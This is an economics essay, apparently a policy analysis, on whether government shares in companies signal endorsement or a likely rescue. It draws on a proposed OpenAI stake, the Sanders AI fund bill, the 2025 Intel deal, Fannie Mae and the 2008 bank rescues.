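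A tax office that uses a company's closing share price gives no opinion of its own on what the company is worth. Under self-assessment, the owner sets the figure. Lenders know that owners want to pay less tax, so a low declaration shouldn't alarm them much. But if the state has a right to buy at the declared price, a purchase suggests that officials think the company is worth more than that.

A state that takes shares in a company endorses their price only if it pays for them. Either way, it loses money if the company fails, and if the shares carry votes, it is partly responsible for what the company does.

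| Method | Price looks right | Rescue looks likely | Conduct looks approved | Could read as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor or formula | Yes, if officials use judgment | Hardly | Hardly | Yes, if officials have seen private accounts |
| Market price | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | No |
| Owner's declaration | Only if the state buys | Hardly | Hardly | Slightly |
| Taking shares | Only if the state pays | Yes | Yes, especially with votes | Yes, if the state usually buys into failing companies |
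| Waiting for a sale | No | Slightly, if the state is owed a lot | Hardly | No |

### What the OpenAI offer would signal

Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, argue that public ownership would tie the government's interests to corporate profit. (Nathan Sanders is not the senator.) They expect a government that owned AI shares to clear away regulations, suppress competition and encourage people to use AI where it isn't appropriate. If a public fund owned Nvidia shares, its managers would want Nvidia to sell as many chips as possible, just as private investors do. Their example is Norway, whose state fund owns large stakes in oil companies. They say this hasn't made the companies greener, and that Norway's dependence on them has held back its climate policy.

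Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent, so it would depend on the industry even if it owned no stock, and its example shows little about shares in particular. Sanders and Schneier would rather tax data centers' energy use or AI tokens, but those taxes would also raise more money as AI use grew. Their argument is better against a stake in a single company. A token tax raises the same amount whether people use ChatGPT or Claude, while a government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would gain if customers switched to ChatGPT.

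The timing of OpenAI's offer made several commentators suspicious. The news came six days after OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public, and 42 state attorneys general were investigating it, according to Tom's Hardware. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* (2026), written for large investors, asks whether the stake would be a way to reduce risk before the listing by making OpenAI harder to attack or tax heavily and easier to present as a national asset. A host of the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) also wondered whether the company wanted closer ties to the administration before going public. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI companies may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition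 and their own trouble making a profit.

Giving the government a 5 percent stake would pay for itself if it raised OpenAI's value by 5.3 percent, or about $45 billion at the March valuation. Investors might well pay that much more if they thought a government stake made another delayed launch or a punitive tax less likely.

But Gans (2026), in *Equity as Tribute*, models companies that give or sell passive stakes to the government that regulates them, and finds that the owners' consent doesn't show whether they benefit. Suppose a company is worth $800 billion, and giving the state 5 percent leads to friendlier rules that raise this to $850 billion. The owners' 95 percent is then worth $807.5 billion, so they gain. Now suppose officials first threaten restrictions that would cut the value to $700 billion, and drop the threat in return for the shares. The owners keep 95 percent of $800 billion,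 which is $760 billion. They agree because that is better than $700 billion, but they are $40 billion worse off than before the threat. An outsider who sees only the gift can't tell whether the owners gained or lost.

Supporters of public stakes reply with Dean Baker's point that the government already shares in company profits and losses through the corporate tax. Avi-Yonah adds that a fall in the value of shares costs the government nothing until it sells, and that it may eventually sell at a gain, as he says it did with General Motors. But the Treasury recovered only about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it put into General Motors, so that example supports the other side. The comparison with the corporate tax is better, but only for a stake in every company, because the corporate tax doesn't make the government richer when one AI company beats another.

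Gans doesn't favor a ban on stakes, because in his model officials normally give shareholders' interests too little weight, and a small passive stake corrects this.

### Government money as a seal of approval

The best evidence on whether public money endorses a company comes from very small companies. The US Small Business Innovation Research program gives research grants to small technology firms. Lerner (1999), in *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, compared 541 firms that had won awards with similar firms that hadn't. Over ten years the winners grew faster and were more likely to raise venture capital, though only in areas where venture investors were already active. Winning several awards didn't bring more growth than winning one. This looks like the effect of an endorsement, since investors would learn little from a second award that they hadn't learned from the first.

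But the winners may have been better firms to begin with. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the Department of Energy's rankings of applicants to compare firms that barely won a grant with firms that barely lost. A first award of about $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later getting venture capital from around 10 percent to 19 percent. Howell concluded that the government's endorsement probably wasn't the reason. The grant helped most when a firm was short of money, which suggests that the cash mattered. She thinks firms used it to build prototypes that impressed investors.

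Howell's design is more convincing because firms just above and just below a cutoff should be nearly identical. But her study covers a single department, and both studies are about firms that investors knew little about. Professional investors can read Anthropic's accounts and don't need the government's opinion. If a public stake endorses a frontier AI company's price, it probably does so for people who don't read the accounts.

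### The belief in a rescue

Until 2008 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were private companies that Congress had created to support the mortgage market. By law, their bonds had to state that the United States did not guarantee them, but most lenders didn't believe this. Passmore (2005), a Federal Reserve economist, estimated in *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* that the two companies could borrow for about 0.4 percentage points less than similar firms. He estimated that this advantage was worth between $120 billion and $180 billion in total, and that shareholders kept roughly half of it. Homebuyers got mortgage rates about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is $140 a year on a $200,000 loan.

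Lenders expected the government to rescue Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and they were right. In September 2008 the government took control of both companies, and it eventually put in about $190 billion. People can therefore expect a rescue even if the government owns no shares in a company, as long as the company is large enough and the government depends on it. A frontier AI company that runs a lot of the government's software might benefit from the same belief, with or without a levy.

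A month later, the Treasury announced that it would put $125 billion into the nine largest American banks in return for preferred shares, while another agency guaranteed their new debt. In *Paulson's Gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2010) used the prices of the banks' shares and of insurance against their default to estimate that the announcement raised the value of all claims on the banks by about $130 billion. They put the cost to taxpayers at $21 billion to $44 billion. Lenders to Citigroup and the three former investment banks gained the most. JPMorgan's shareholders lost money, perhaps because their bank needed help least.

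These figures measure a real rescue during a panic, so a stake in a healthy company would have a much smaller effect. Lenders gained much more than shareholders, which suggests looking for the effect among lenders first.

The Treasury had pressed all nine banks to accept so that none of them would look weak. *Bailout Stigma* (2020) explains why a voluntary program makes its users look bad. Suppose four companies each have an asset to sell. The assets are worth $40 million, $60 million, $80 million and $100 million, but only the owners know which is which. The government offers $80 million for any of them, and all four companies need cash badly enough to sell at that price. The assets are worth only $70 million on average. Private buyers will match the $80 million only if the assets they buy are worth that much on average, so the assets the government buys must be worth less on average. Anyone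 who hears that a company sold to the government therefore has reason to think less of it.

Governments used to buy into companies mainly during crises. Sancho (2026), of the research group Global Trade Alert, finds that these purchases jumped in 2009, when European governments restructured banks, and in 2020, during the pandemic, but finds no crisis that explains the stakes of 2025. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* argues that the recent American purchases are attempts to build industries that don't depend on China, rather than bailouts. Investors in 2025 treated a public stake as good news, whereas in 2009 it was a sign of trouble.

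### Intel and the stakes that followed

The largest recent case is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake, 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, according to Intel's announcement. It paid with $8.9 billion that it had awarded to Intel but not yet handed over. The government got no board seat or special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant for another 5 percent, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories.

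Under its terms, the government's stake in Intel is about as passive as a stake can be. But Intel announced the deal as a sign of the administration's "confidence" in the company, about two weeks after President Trump called for its chief executive to resign.

The announcement also didn't mention how the government got the shares. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court papers from a shareholder's lawsuit. According to Intel's notes of a phone call, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes described the proposed terms as unattractive, and the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. If the shareholder is right, the deal is close to Gans's second case, and investors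 can't learn from the $20.47 price what officials thought Intel was worth.

Intel's shares rose 5.5 percent on the day, according to Fortune (2025). If investors had already been counting on the grants, giving up a tenth of the company for them should have lowered the price by about a tenth. So they presumably saw some other benefit, such as getting the money at once or having the president on Intel's side. But one day's price is weak evidence, because news of the talks had leaked the week before and the whole market rose about 1.5 percent that day after a speech by the Federal Reserve chair.

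Rami and Griffin, in *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (2026), and Schaeffer's Research, in *Tracking Government Stakes and Stock Performance* (2026), report that smaller companies had larger reactions.

| Company | What it got besides a new shareholder | First reaction | By late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Grants it had already won | Up 5.5% in a day | Up more than 300% |
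| MP Materials, rare earths | A ten-year purchase contract with guaranteed minimum earnings | Up 50% in a day, over 150% in five weeks | Up 87% |
| Trilogy Metals, mining | Approval of a road to its mining claims | From $2.09 to as much as $10.60 within days | $3.62 |

By August, Trilogy's share price had fallen about two thirds from its peak. Small investors had rushed to guess which company the government would buy into next. An analyst at the investment bank Jefferies told Rami and Griffin that shareholders now saw the government as "a customer and a spokesperson". Jefferies' *When Washington Takes a Stake* counts 37 such deals since January 2025, worth $27.6 billion. Share prices usually jumped at first, but what happened later depended on the terms of the deal. MP Materials kept much of its gain, while Lithium Americas, which gave the government shares when the two renegotiated a loan,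 fell by about half. This suggests that investors soon stop paying for an endorsement but keep paying for a guaranteed customer.

These companies were not chosen at random, and Intel's shares have moved mostly with demand for AI chips. According to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026), the government's Intel stake was worth about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. The November value was still 2.75 times what the government paid. On 2 July, near the peak, Trump said on television that "we" had made $60 billion or $70 billion. An investor who took his remarks as an endorsement and bought Intel shares then would have lost heavily by November.

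### Designs that might mute the signal

A levy on every company above a threshold can't single out a favorite, and the Sanders bill covers so many kinds of company that nobody would read it as an endorsement of OpenAI. But the bill calls its target "systemically important" AI activity, and regulators use almost the same words for banks whose failure could bring down the financial system. In 1984 an official told Congress that the eleven largest American banks were too big to fail. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that shares in those banks rose by about 1.3 percent more than expected, while other banks' shares fell. The bill's low threshold helps, because no one expects Congress to rescue every company with $200 million in receipts. A levy on only the three or four largest AI companies would look much more like the 1984 list. The bill would lose nothing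 by dropping the label.

Removing negotiation prevents the trades that made the Intel deal hard to interpret, because a company that owes shares under a general law has nothing to offer for a favor and officials have nothing to threaten it with. Where the government negotiates anyway, Gans proposes a limit on the size of the stake and a minimum price, equal to what the shares would be worth if the government owned none. Intel's daily share price gave a rough idea of that value. For OpenAI, the minimum price would rule out the gift, and somebody would have to value 5 percent of an unlisted company.

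Non-voting shares would make it harder to blame the state for a company's decisions or to claim the state approved them. They would do less to prevent favoritism, because the state would still profit when the company does well. Universal Asset Owners remarks that a large holder without votes "still has the regulator's phone". The US government's Intel stake has votes, which the government has promised, with some exceptions, not to use independently, but investors still saw the government as a powerful supporter of the company.

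Published disclaimers have a mixed record. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stated that the government did not guarantee their securities, which was legally accurate, but the government rescued them anyway. Every American prospectus must state that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved the securities, and investors seem to accept this. The commission treats all companies alike and owns shares in none of them, so its disclaimer is consistent with its behavior. A statement that the government takes no view of OpenAI's value would be hard to believe when the president talks on television about the profit on the government's last investment.

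The Sanders bill's no-bailout clause leaves Congress free to use money from outside the fund, and in 2008 Congress took only about two weeks to approve $700 billion for the banks. The clause also gives lenders, who gained the most from the bank rescue, no reason to expect losses. A promise not to bail out a company would be more believable if the law made lenders take losses before the company received any public money, for example by turning part of its debt into shares. A future Congress could repeal that requirement too, but lenders who counted on a repeal would risk losing money.

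Keeping the regulator separate from the fund protects the credibility of the regulator's approvals. Suppose half of all new models are safe, and an impartial regulator approves all the safe ones and 10 percent of the unsafe ones. Then 91 percent of approved models are safe. If the regulator also wants the fund's shares to rise, and so approves 40 percent of the unsafe models, only 71 percent of approved models are safe. Customers would have less reason to trust even a properly made approval, because they couldn't tell it from a biased one.

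Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* recommends a separate fund outside any ministry that regulates or buys AI. The fund's votes should be capped or suspended, and it should have either no board seats or independent directors with a narrow financial job. The Sanders bill follows only part of this advice. Its commission would have seven members, with at most four from one party, and the president could remove them only for cause, according to the text published by the U.S. Senate. Members couldn't own shares in AI companies or work for one for five years after leaving. But the commission would sit inside the Treasury, which would also collect the levy and value the unlisted shares.

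The bill also gives the fund votes and board seats, and the fund's directors would have a legal duty to promote public safety. A state that can block a company's decisions can't plausibly claim to have no opinion of the ones it allows. If a company launched a dangerous model, it could point out that the public's directors sat on its board. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, which would show when the fund had opposed a decision, but also when it had voted in favor, and a company could advertise that support.

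### What would settle it

Borrowing costs would be the best test of whether investors expect a rescue. Suppose lenders think a company has a 2 percent chance of defaulting each year and that they would lose half their money if it did. They need about 1 percentage point of extra interest to cover the expected loss, but only half a point if they believe the government would step in half of the time. Economists could compare the interest rates of companies that got a selective stake with those of similar rivals. If a universal levy passed, they could compare companies just above and just below the receipts threshold. If rates fell after selective stakes but not after the levy, that would be good evidence that one rule for everybody keeps investors from expecting a rescue.

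Researchers could use share prices to test whether investors treat a public stake as an endorsement of the company's valuation, provided they separate deals that came with contracts or permits from deals in which the government only became a shareholder. A price jump that fades within months would suggest that small investors were copying the government. To test whether customers treat the stake as an endorsement of safety, researchers could show them the same AI product with and without a line saying that the government owns part of the company, and ask how far they would trust it with their medical records.

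The Intel lawsuit may provide a test in reverse, because the shareholder wants the court to cancel the government's stake. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026. An investment chief whose firm owns Intel shares told Rami and Griffin that the government's backing was helping to hold up the price. If the court cancels the deal, Intel gets back about a tenth of its shares but may lose its grants and the government's support. If its bonds then fall as well as its shares, that would suggest that lenders had also been counting on the government.
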